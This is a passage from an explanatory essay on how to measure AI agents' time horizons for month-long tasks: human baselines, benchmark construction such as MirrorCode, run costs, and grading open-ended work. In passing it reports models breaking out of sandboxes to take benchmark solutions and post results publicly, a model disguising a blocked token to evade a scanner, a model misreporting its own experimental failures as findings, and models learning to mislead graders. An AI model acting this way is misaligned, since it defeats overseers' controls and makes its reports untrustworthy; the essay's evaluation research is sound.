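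The essay's author accepted part of this criticism in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, agreeing that horizons are quite sensitive to the baselines and that METR needs better ones. The author's estimated date for human-level horizons changed less, moving from early to late 2026 with a stronger human baseline. Researchers running a month-long suite should publish how many people failed and why, alongside the times of those who succeeded. They could then report the 50% horizon and the human success rate together, without calculating where the curves cross.

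### Cheaper ways to set a task's length

METR already relies on estimates of human time for most long tasks. Cotra noted in March that this is one reason the latest models' horizons are noisier than those from 2025. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges in its November report that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates too. The 27-hour horizon from Kinniment and colleagues therefore depends largely on estimates. If those estimates were all double the true times, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours and a month-long horizon would arrive one doubling time later.

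Averaging estimates from several experts reduces the errors they don't share. The geometric mean of four independent estimates would be within a factor of two of the actual time in about 80% of cases. But experts in the same field probably share some errors, such as forgetting how long debugging takes. Averaging doesn't remove these, and only timed attempts can reveal them.

Researchers don't need to time every task to do this. They could estimate the lengths of all 30 tasks, time people on some of them, and adjust the other estimates by the average discrepancy. Eighteen successful baselines would cost about $600,000 under the earlier assumptions. METR's noise figures imply that, with 80% confidence, timing three people on each of six tasks would let researchers estimate the experts' shared error to within a factor of 1.8, while timing one person on each of 18 tasks would let them estimate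 it to within a factor of 1.5. Spreading the baselines out is better because timing a second person on the same task doesn't show whether the experts misjudged the other tasks. The individual lengths would still be noisy, and the longest estimates would still tend to be too long.

Timing separate parts of a project is another way to save hours. Four people could each do a quarter of a month-long task, with researchers supplying correct results for the earlier parts. Fast and slow workers would partly balance out, so the total time would vary about as much as an estimate from three full baselines, while requiring a third as many hours of successful work. The total would be somewhat higher than a geometric mean, which gives slow workers less weight. A failed attempt would also waste a week instead of a month. But no one would have to deal with mistakes made in earlier parts, and whoever divides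 the project would already have done some of the planning. The method works best for projects that divide easily, but there is the least reason to count those as single month-long tasks.

Companies' records of finished projects cost almost nothing to collect and cover real work that lasted months. But they usually give only dates, so researchers have to guess the working hours, and they cover work by insiders, who are much faster than newcomers. Abandoned projects may leave no usable record, which brings back the survivorship bias. The records seem more useful as a check on experts' estimates than as a replacement for baselines.

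### People who will work without AI

A baseline should show how long the work takes a person without AI's help, and fewer people now want to work that way. METR encountered this problem in its randomized trials comparing how fast software developers work with and without AI. In the first study, early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in the follow-up, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The raw data therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, and METR now considers this form of trial unreliable.

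The same reluctance would affect baselines. If AI lets a programmer finish a month-long project in half the time, spending the month working unassisted means finishing one project instead of two. Higher pay would attract some programmers, but they may not be typical. They might be experts who gain little from AI because they are already fast, or people who have not kept up with current tools and are slow for other reasons too. The first group would make tasks look too short and the second too long, so the direction of the error is uncertain. Programmers who have worked with AI for years may also lose practice at working without it, so the pool could get worse over time.

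Enforcing the rules is also harder over a month. Researchers can watch a recording of an eight-hour session, but checking 180 attempts of 167 hours each would require a lot of staff time or an AI monitor. A contractor working at home could get help on a second computer that the recording doesn't show. METR also found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

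One alternative is to let baseliners use AI. In a pilot study reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

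This design makes recruitment easier, since nobody has to give up AI, but it compares one model's help with another's. That is a problem for time horizons, because the same work took eight hours with one assistant and 4.4 with the next. A "month-long" task timed with the latest model would therefore get shorter with each release. Researchers could avoid this by giving every baseliner the same model, even after newer ones come out. Task lengths would then be in hours of work with that model, and researchers could convert them into unassisted hours using a set of tasks timed both with and without it. But the model would have to remain available, and METR could not re-test some older models for TH1.1 because their developers had withdrawn them from public use.

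## Building long tasks and running agents on them

Paying people to attempt a month-long task is worthwhile only if the task is well built. Its environment must contain everything needed to do the task, and its instructions must give a competent worker a fair chance. It needs a check that only a real solution can pass, and the solution should not be in the agent's training data. Someone also has to test the task for faults before anyone can trust the results. Nearly all of these requirements are harder to meet as tasks get longer.

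### Why long tasks are hard to build

Agents work in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from everything outside the task. A one-hour task may need only a few files and a command line. A month of ordinary software work usually involves looking things up online and installing other people's code, and an agent could use any of these outside connections to find the answer.

Long runs also give an agent more time to break out of its environment, since an hour spent looking for a weakness is a small part of a run that lasts for days. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In one, two models attempting a benchmark called ExploitGym broke out of OpenAI's research environment and took the solutions from a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, a model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then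 posted its results publicly on GitHub.

Unclear instructions also do more damage in long tasks. Someone who misreads a month-long task might spend three weeks building the wrong thing, compared with an hour wasted on a one-hour task. Employees avoid this by asking questions, but METR's tasks don't include anyone to ask. The task's author can spell everything out instead, but that means doing some of the planning for the worker.

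A longer task is also more likely to contain a fault. If every eight hours of work had a 5% chance of containing a fault serious enough to spoil the task, an eight-hour task would be sound 95% of the time, but a 167-hour task only 34% of the time. The surest way to find such faults is for a person to do the whole task, which takes as long as a baseline. Agents can test tasks more cheaply, but when an agent fails, researchers still have to work out whether the agent or the task was at fault. This is hardest for the tasks a suite needs most, the ones no agent can yet complete.

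Keeping the solution secret is also harder for long tasks. An author can invent a one-hour task and solve it privately, but few can spend months on a project that nobody else will see. Long tasks therefore tend to come from finished work, much of which is public. A model is less likely to have memorized 60,000 lines of code exactly than 60, but having memorized the program's structure could still save it a lot of planning.

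### How METR lengthened its suite

METR avoided most of this work when it enlarged TH1 because all 73 tasks it added already existed in HCAST. These tasks were not in the 2025 study but later passed METR's quality checks.

METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, which made recent measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the new mix of tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Month-long tasks would probably differ from the old ones even more, so researchers would need to run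 some older models on them to distinguish a change in the tasks from a change in the agents.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized METR for adding so few tasks and called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR had said in January that raising the ceiling of its measurements was a priority, and the harder TH2 followed in November. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow almost sevenfold in those ten months. Five working days is now only one and a half times the best measured horizon, so even the proposed tasks would soon be too short.

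Newsroom America reports that, besides TH2's longer tasks, the November update included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research, such as designing new evaluations. People have to score these tasks. There is a cheaper way to get to month-long tasks when they can be checked automatically.

### Rebuilding existing software

If an agent has to reproduce an existing program, the original shows what the correct behavior is. *MirrorCode* presents a benchmark of such tasks, which Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent gets a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. When the documentation is unclear, the agent can try an input on the original and see what happens. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to programming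 language interpreters.

This setup solves the problem of fairness. The original program exists, so the task is possible, and the agent can find out everything it needs to know by running that program. Nobody has to write a model solution. The setup works for programs of very different sizes, and Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's developers, has suggested that it could extend to projects as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

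Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a rebuilt program must match the original's output on all of them. An agent could cheat by storing the answers to the example tests in a table, so Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. It could also write a program that runs the original, so Epoch scores the rebuilt program in a separate sandbox without the original. The agents have no internet access. When Epoch instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

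Hidden tests are much better at catching common errors than rare ones. One of the targets, gotree, has 2,001 tests, and about 680 of them would be hidden if the average rate applied. If the tests were a random sample of possible inputs, those 680 would almost always catch a bug affecting 1% of inputs but would miss a bug affecting 0.1% about half the time.

Requiring agents to pass every test is strict, and more so for programs with more tests. If an agent were equally likely to pass each of gotree's 2,001 tests, independently of the others, it would need a 99.97% chance on each test to have even odds of passing them all. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 and failed one test of an obscure command for editing dates. They don't count as solutions, although Epoch reasonably describes them as near-perfect. According to the MirrorCode paper, as Clark quotes it, 17 of the 25 programs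 had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. A pass mark of 99% would therefore raise the share of programs that AI has rebuilt from 68% to 84%.

Individual models did less well than that combined total. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and says no model completed any of the largest tasks. But the paper says Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both can be true if pkl is not in the largest category, or if its rebuild, like gotree's, fell just short of perfect.

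It is less clear whether any of these tasks is a month long. Epoch and METR believe that gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about half a work-month to four work-months. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, without human help. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before MirrorCode's release, Adamczewski said that the benchmark's human times were guesses and that there were no data on them. He guessed several weeks for another program that AI had rebuilt, a converter for the text format Markdown, but called that guess extremely speculative. Timing even a few people on gotree would make the benchmark much more useful for measuring horizons.

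The other weakness is that most of the targets are open-source programs whose code the models have probably seen in training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. This is fairly good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the results, but it doesn't show how much memory helped. Epoch also keeps three of the targets private, which protects those three from people training on the benchmark itself.

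### Compilers and computer-checked proofs

A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, is also easy to check, because researchers can compile existing software with it and see whether the software works. The C compiler that Cotra listed among jobs that would take a person weeks or months came from an Anthropic experiment by Nicholas Carlini. Adamczewski has the impression that Carlini ended the experiment largely on a gut feeling, when progress seemed to be stalling and attempts at optimization were introducing new bugs. Adamczewski also wondered whether Carlini had decided not to spend more than $20,000 on computing.

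As the example shows, the length of such a task depends heavily on where it ends. Writing a compiler that handles a few projects might take a month, but it would take far longer to write one that compiles every major C project and produces code that runs as fast as code from the long-established compiler GCC. A benchmark would have to set the finishing point before any agent started. It could also set several, so that the same project provided tasks of a week, a month and a year.

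Software can also check formal proofs in mathematics. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this takes much less time than checking the proof by hand. Researchers could choose recent theorems whose formal proofs might take a person a month to write, give each one to a single agent without further help, and repeat the attempt several times. Each theorem would be useful only for a limited time, however, because later models could train on any published formal proof.

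Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty, because there is no solution to remember. For Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians contribute unsolved problems, each with a program that can verify an answer. But because no one has solved these problems, we don't know how long they would take a person. A problem that several mathematicians have each spent a month on without success might take another month or another decade. Researchers can use these problems to test what AI can do, but can't place them on a scale of human hours.

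### Are these tasks too well specified?

Unlike most month-long jobs, MirrorCode tasks come with a finished copy of the result, so the agent can find out exactly what the program should print for any input. It can also run its work against the visible tests at any time, which gives it a good idea of how much is left to do. Adamczewski thinks this is part of why agents can keep working for many times the length of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

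Precise instructions help people too. If they helped people and agents equally, they would only make the task shorter, and the time horizon would still be accurate. But they may help agents more, because an agent can compare thousands of outputs without getting bored or tired.

The results for gotree suggest that they do. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, a task estimated to take a person 80 to 680 hours. METR had not published a horizon for Opus 4.7 when it last updated its measurements in May, but it put Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, an agent with that horizon would have an 8 to 24% chance of completing a task of gotree's estimated length. An agent would need a horizon 2.7 doublings longer to have even odds on an 80-hour task. At the recent pace, that would take almost ten months, but Opus 4.7 was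 already available by May. Part of the gap could come from overestimated human times, and gotree is one of the benchmark's most successful examples. Still, the simplest explanation is that a fully specified task is easier for agents than other tasks of the same length.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions, each simple to write. This is at least partly plausible for gotree, which has more than 40 commands. If the commands had nothing in common, a 240-hour rebuild would be 40 separate six-hour jobs. But commands in one toolkit usually share code for reading and storing data, and an agent that can't see the source has to design that shared code itself. A compiler or interpreter is probably harder to divide, because its parts depend on one another more.

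A milder version of the objection applies to METR's own tasks. METR describes them as much cleaner than real work, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 study. Using longer tasks with even more exact specifications would therefore increase measured horizons even if agents got no better at ordinary projects.

Researchers could test how much the specification matters by running the same targets in several versions. One version would include everything MirrorCode now provides, another would leave out the example tests, and a third would give only the documentation. They would have to adjust the scoring so that agents didn't lose points for details they couldn't have known. If agents' success rates fell sharply between versions while human times hardly changed, researchers could infer little about less fully specified work from a horizon measured on the full version.

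Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues that people should conclude from a benchmark result only that a system can do tasks like those in the benchmark. MirrorCode could then show that an agent has a month-long horizon on fully specified software. That would be useful because companies need to rewrite old programs in new languages. That horizon should be reported separately from a horizon on mixed tasks.

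### What it costs to run the agents

Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a small development set, where researchers choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review the results. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

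Month-long tasks would need fewer runs, but each would take much longer. One attempt at a large MirrorCode task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Take the suite of 30 month-long tasks from the earlier example, with six runs on each, and suppose that a run has a 1% chance per day of hitting a technical fault:

| | Runs like the one on gotree | Runs like the 19-day attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $251 | $2,600 |
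| Cost of 180 runs | $45,000 | $468,000 |
| Runs finishing without a fault | 99% | 83% |

Even the higher total is well below the $3 million cost of timing people on the same suite. But the human times can be reused, while each new model needs its own runs. At $468,000 a model, running the agents would have cost more than timing people by the seventh model.

Calendar time may matter more than money. In the right-hand column, about 31 of the 180 runs would break. If researchers had to restart them from the beginning, the evaluation would take 38 days or more even with all runs in parallel, and the best horizon would grow by about 27% in the meantime. Saving each run's state at regular intervals would avoid most of this delay.

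Researchers must also decide how large a budget of money, tokens or time to give an agent. Many software benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task, which is too little for a serious attempt at weeks of work. The MirrorCode paper allowed 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs and set no time limit. Epoch's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, so it would cut off a run like the 19-day one. An agent that fails because it runs out of time or tokens might have succeeded with more. Before the release, Adamczewski was unsure whether a larger budget alone would let agents complete the hardest programs then in the benchmark. Reports of a month-long horizon should therefore state the budget used to measure it.

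Past costs are a poor guide to that budget. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

The software around the model can also change the result. When METR moved its evaluations from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Most of the differences could have been due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria. The critics who asked for longer tasks also complained that METR didn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they believed accounted for much of the practical progress during 2025. METR now lists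 both among the scaffolds it may use. The choice could matter more over a month, because an agent working that long has to keep track of its earlier work, usually by replacing old parts of the record with summaries.

Checking for cheating also takes longer when each run leaves days of records. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. An agent trying to avoid detection can make such searches unreliable. In another incident that Clark describes, an OpenAI model was trying to use an access token that a scanner was blocking. It split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the full token never appeared in the text. Automatic monitors can look for this behavior, but people would still have to check what they flag. MirrorCode reduces the review needed by making common shortcuts useless, and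 this advantage grows as runs get longer.

### Using AI to build the tasks

Harder benchmarks cost more to make. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000. Adamczewski expects the value of a good benchmark to rise along with its cost, because more depends on knowing what AI can do. He may be right that the value will keep up with the cost, but a benchmark also has to be ready before agents outgrow it. Many of the tasks he made early in MirrorCode's development had become too easy for the best models before the benchmark came out.

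When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that using AI for programming had doubled his speed on MirrorCode, though he noted that people are bad at estimating this. He thought that having three engineers would also have made the project much faster. If AI or more engineers cut the time needed to build a suite from six months to three, the best time horizon at release would be about 48 hours instead of 86, assuming it was 27 hours when work began and kept growing at its recent pace.

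Coming up with good tasks is harder to delegate to AI. In METR's November test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Burnham has found that AI is also not very good at finding mathematics problems that are unsolved, interesting and possible to verify automatically. For now, AI seems more useful for turning a person's idea into a working task than for coming up with one.

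Burnham advises making one sample task and trying it on a current agent before building the rest. For a suite of month-long tasks, this could take a few days and a few thousand dollars. If the agent succeeded, the researchers would know to aim for harder tasks while they could still change their plans.

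## Scoring weeks of open-ended work

Software can check a compiler or a rebuilt program, but a person has to judge the results of most month-long jobs. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report covers only tasks with checkable answers. A suite of more ordinary work would need a different criterion for success, and the choice of criterion can change a measured horizon as much as a year of progress does.

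### One project, four scores

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new bus lanes have made journeys faster. It provides two years of raw bus location records and asks for a cleaned data set, the analysis code and a report. The project would take a skilled person about a month. Two agents finish it. Agent A's report is tidy and well written, but it only compares journeys before and after the lanes opened. Traffic fell across the city that year, so the lanes may have had no effect. Agent B correctly compares streets that got lanes with similar streets that didn't, but it saves a data file in the wrong format and labels its charts badly.

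With algorithmic scoring, a program checks that the code runs, the files have the right format and the code reproduces the numbers in the report. Agent A passes and Agent B fails. The program can't check whether the comparison makes sense. The task's author could use artificial data with a known effect and check how close each agent's estimate comes, but then the project would have an answer key, which real research doesn't have.

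A rubric is a list of things that good work should include, and a grader marks each item separately. With 20 equal items, Agent A might get 18 and Agent B 15. Agent A loses only two items for the missing comparison, although it ruins the study. Giving those items more weight would help, but only if the rubric's author foresaw the mistake, and a month of work can go wrong in many ways. Detailed rubrics also take a lot of work to write. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, has 8,316 rubric items for 20 papers, or more than 400 per paper.

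In pairwise grading, a grader looks at two projects side by side and picks the better one. An expert would probably prefer Agent B's, while a hurried reader might prefer Agent A's. Researchers can combine many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two competitors, and σ is the same function as in the time horizon formula. Suppose a new model's work beats an older model's 70% of the time, and the older model's beats human work 40% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives 2.33 × 0.67 = 1.56, so the new model's work should beat human work about 61% of the time. But a project that beats human work may still be unusable, since both could be poor.

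With holistic scoring, an expert looks at everything and decides whether the city could use it. This is the closest of the four to what an employer does, and it can catch mistakes that nobody expected. It also depends the most on who the expert is and how strict the standard is:

| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Pass | Fail |
| Rubric of 20 equal items | 90% | 75% |
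| Pairwise, by an expert | Loses | Wins |
| Holistic, usable exactly as delivered | Fail | Fail |
| Holistic, usable after an hour of repairs | Fail | Pass |

### What pass or fail leaves out

Measuring a time horizon requires scoring every run as a pass or a fail. This loses little information on a ten-minute task, but on a month-long task it gives an agent that finished nearly everything the same failing score as one that got nowhere.

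Both projects fail the strictest standard, but Agent B's near miss could be worth a lot to an employer. If an expert spends eight hours reviewing Agent B's project and one hour repairing it, the city gets a month-long study for nine hours of human work instead of 167. Agent A's project could take weeks to fix, because someone would have to choose comparison streets and redo most of the analysis.

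Researchers could record repair time, the hours a skilled person would need to make the work acceptable. It uses the same unit as task length, and it would show progress long before agents started to pass. But graders would usually have to estimate it, and their estimates would probably be as noisy as estimates of task length.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Early evidence on how much the scoring method matters comes from coding tasks. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time. METR's reviewers also checked whether a maintainer could add the code to the project without changes, and found that none of it was ready. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low-quality code. Even the code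 that passed the maintainers' tests would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average.

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents could not, so the result probably understates what the agents could do with one round of feedback.

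Such rejections can have a very large effect on the horizon. Suppose experts accept a share a of the work that passes automatic checks, and that this share is the same for tasks of every length. The agent's chance of producing acceptable work is then

a/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon under automatic scoring. Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the new horizon:

t = h(2a − 1)^(1/β)

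For an agent with a 27-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 used earlier:

| Share of passing work that experts accept | New 50% horizon | Equivalent delay at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 hours | none |
| 90% | 18.6 hours | 1.9 months |
| 80% | 11.5 hours | 4.4 months |
| 70% | 5.9 hours | 7.9 months |
| 60% | 1.8 hours | 13.9 months |

If experts accept half or less, the agent has no 50% horizon, because even on the shortest tasks it can't get more than half of its work accepted. In practice experts would accept most one-line fixes, so the horizon wouldn't disappear. But they would probably reject a larger share of month-long projects, where there is more to object to, so the gap between the two horizons could widen as agents take on longer work.

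Reviewers sometimes reject good human work too. In METR's follow-up, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they were shown, although the projects had merged all of them. With a = 0.68, the formula reduces a 27-hour horizon to 4.9 hours, even if the agent's passing work is as good as those human changes. Graders of month-long projects should therefore see some human work mixed in with the agent's, without being told which is which, because an agent's acceptance rate is much more informative when compared with the human rate.

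Agents have improved since those studies. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks differ from METR's, so the rise from zero to about half isn't a measured trend, but agents can clearly now write some code that maintainers would merge. A score of about half also leaves room to compare future models.

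### Work without an answer key

Code comes with tests, but Epoch AI has used human graders to score a wider range of work, giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch scored their work against the standards it sets for employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

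*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a further trial in November, in which Epoch tested six models and graded their work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analyzing a data center, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

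An average of 82% and a success rate of zero are easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items, an agent must meet all of them, and it meets each with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 96.6% | 50% |

An agent could go from meeting 65% of items to meeting 82% and still fail every task in a small trial. Item scores show this progress, while pass/fail scores would show it only much later, and then quite suddenly. Real items aren't independent, because an agent that understands a task well tends to meet many of them together, so actual pass rates should be higher than independence would imply.

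Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric items doesn't put a model 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. GPT-6 Astra might lose only a few rubric items for this, but anyone relying on its report would draw a false conclusion.

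The zero also needs careful interpretation, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation after finding that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, the success rate on the rest stays low however much the models improve. A suite for measuring horizons should keep tasks that AI can already do.

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took people a median of 11.5 hours. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete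 or malformed work. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring method is still useful, because the benchmark also used pairwise grading, which could separate agents that had nearly identical success rates close to zero.

METR's suite has had a related problem from the start. In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that benchmark tasks usually lack. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the study's main result. That seems too strong, because a success rate without task lengths doesn't give a time horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at similar rates on both halves. But all of those tasks had automatic scoring, so even the messier half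 was easier to grade than the bus-lane study would be.

METR's newer judgment tasks have no such automatic check. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But according to Faisal, METR acknowledges that it has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore may not hold for this kind of work.

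### What expert grading costs

Suppose experts grade the suite of 30 month-long tasks from the earlier examples, with six runs on each task and eight hours of review for each run:

30 tasks × 6 runs × 8 hours = 1,440 hours

That is more than eight work-months for each model. At $100 an hour it would cost $144,000, and people qualified to judge a month of specialist work may well charge more. Comparing six models, as Epoch did, would take 8,640 hours. Grading the 180 human baseline attempts would add another 1,440 hours, but would only have to be done once.

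Eight hours is also less than 5% of the time a person would spend doing the project. It's enough to read the bus-lane report, run the code and notice that Agent A had no comparison streets. It may not be enough to find a mistake in how the agent cleaned two years of records. If one grader had a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw, at least one of two graders working independently would find it 91% of the time, but total grading time would double to 2,880 hours.

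Some of this work is avoidable. Automatic checks can reject projects whose code doesn't run. If only 40% of runs passed, graders would need 576 hours to review the remaining 72 projects. Researchers could also grade one run per task instead of six, which would take 240 hours. Repeated runs on the same task usually end the same way, so the other five add less information than five independent runs would.

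### Can AI do the grading?

AI graders are cheap enough to read every run in full, and they agree with people fairly well on small judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In PaperBench, OpenAI compared an AI grader's decisions on individual rubric items with experts' and got an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Current models should do better on both tests. Neither test involved deciding whether a month of work was usable as a whole.

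METR's November update includes a more relevant test, in which models scored philosophical arguments. No program can check the answer, so the scorer has to weigh an argument as a grader would weigh a report. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, which doesn't say by how much. This result is a reason not to assume that agents capable of long, checkable tasks can also grade open-ended ones. However, philosophy may be unusually hard, and a model that scores arguments badly could still notice a missing comparison in a traffic study.

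AI graders can also be biased toward AI work. In Epoch's November trial, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters most when researchers compare agents with people, because the bias would make agents look closer to human level than they are. Using a grader from a different company might reduce the problem, but models trained in similar ways may share preferences and blind spots, and adding more AI graders wouldn't remove errors that they all make.

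Agents may also learn to produce work that looks good to the grader but isn't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training models on people's ratings made their answers no more likely to be correct, but made people working under time limits more likely to accept wrong ones. The rate of wrongly accepted answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. AI graders may be more vulnerable than human graders, since developers can use them to rate millions of answers during training. An agent could learn what such a grader rates highly, much as some agents learn to cheat automatic checks.

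Even a fairly accurate grader can give misleading results when success is rare. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 10% of month-long projects, and an AI grader accepts 80% of the good projects and 15% of the bad ones. The share it accepts is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5%

The measured success rate is more than twice the true one, and 63% of the accepted projects are bad. If experts have measured the grader's two error rates, researchers can correct the result:

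true rate = (accepted share − f)/(1 − m − f)

Here f is the share of bad projects that the grader accepts, and m is the share of good projects that it rejects. With f = 0.15 and m = 0.20, the formula gives the true rate of 10%. But if researchers thought f was 0.20, they would estimate a rate of 2.5%.

To measure f to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, experts would have to review about 196 bad projects. At eight hours each, that is 1,568 hours, more than the 1,440 hours needed to grade all 180 runs by hand. The AI grader saves expert time only if researchers can reuse the same error rates for several models. They can't safely do that if each new model gets better at producing bad work that the grader passes.

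AI graders seem more useful as assistants for now. They can check that the report's numbers match the code, search the records for suspicious steps and list possible flaws for an expert to confirm, while a person still makes the final decision. If this cut each review from eight hours to four, the full evaluation would take 720 hours. Experts should also review some projects without the AI's list, to find out whether it distracts them from other mistakes.

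### What a small sample can show

Expert grading is much cheaper if researchers only want to know whether agents have reached a month-long horizon. Suppose an agent attempts five month-long projects, chosen at random from a larger set, and fails all of them. If it had at least a 50% chance of succeeding at each project, the chance of five failures would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five failures are therefore fairly strong evidence that its horizon on this kind of work is below a month. The grading would take 40 hours, which almost any organization that tests AI could pay for.

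A mixed result is much less informative. If the agent succeeded on five projects out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 19% to 81%. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding 50% horizons would run from 14 hours to more than 11 work-months. Researchers would know that agents can sometimes do a month of open-ended work, which would be important in itself, but they couldn't say how long the horizon was.

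Small samples also make progress hard to measure. If one model succeeded on 2 projects out of 20 and its successor on 6, the success rate would have tripled, but two equally capable models would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time. Repair times or rubric scores could reveal the improvement sooner, because each project would provide more information than a pass or a fail.

Experts can also explain why a project failed. In the bus-lane example, if ten attempts failed because of badly formatted files, that would suggest agents were close to doing the work, and better instructions might fix most of the failures. If the attempts failed because they lacked comparison streets, that would suggest weak research judgment. The success rate would be zero in both cases, but researchers would have different reasons to expect the next model to succeed.

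## What a benchmark can show near its longest tasks

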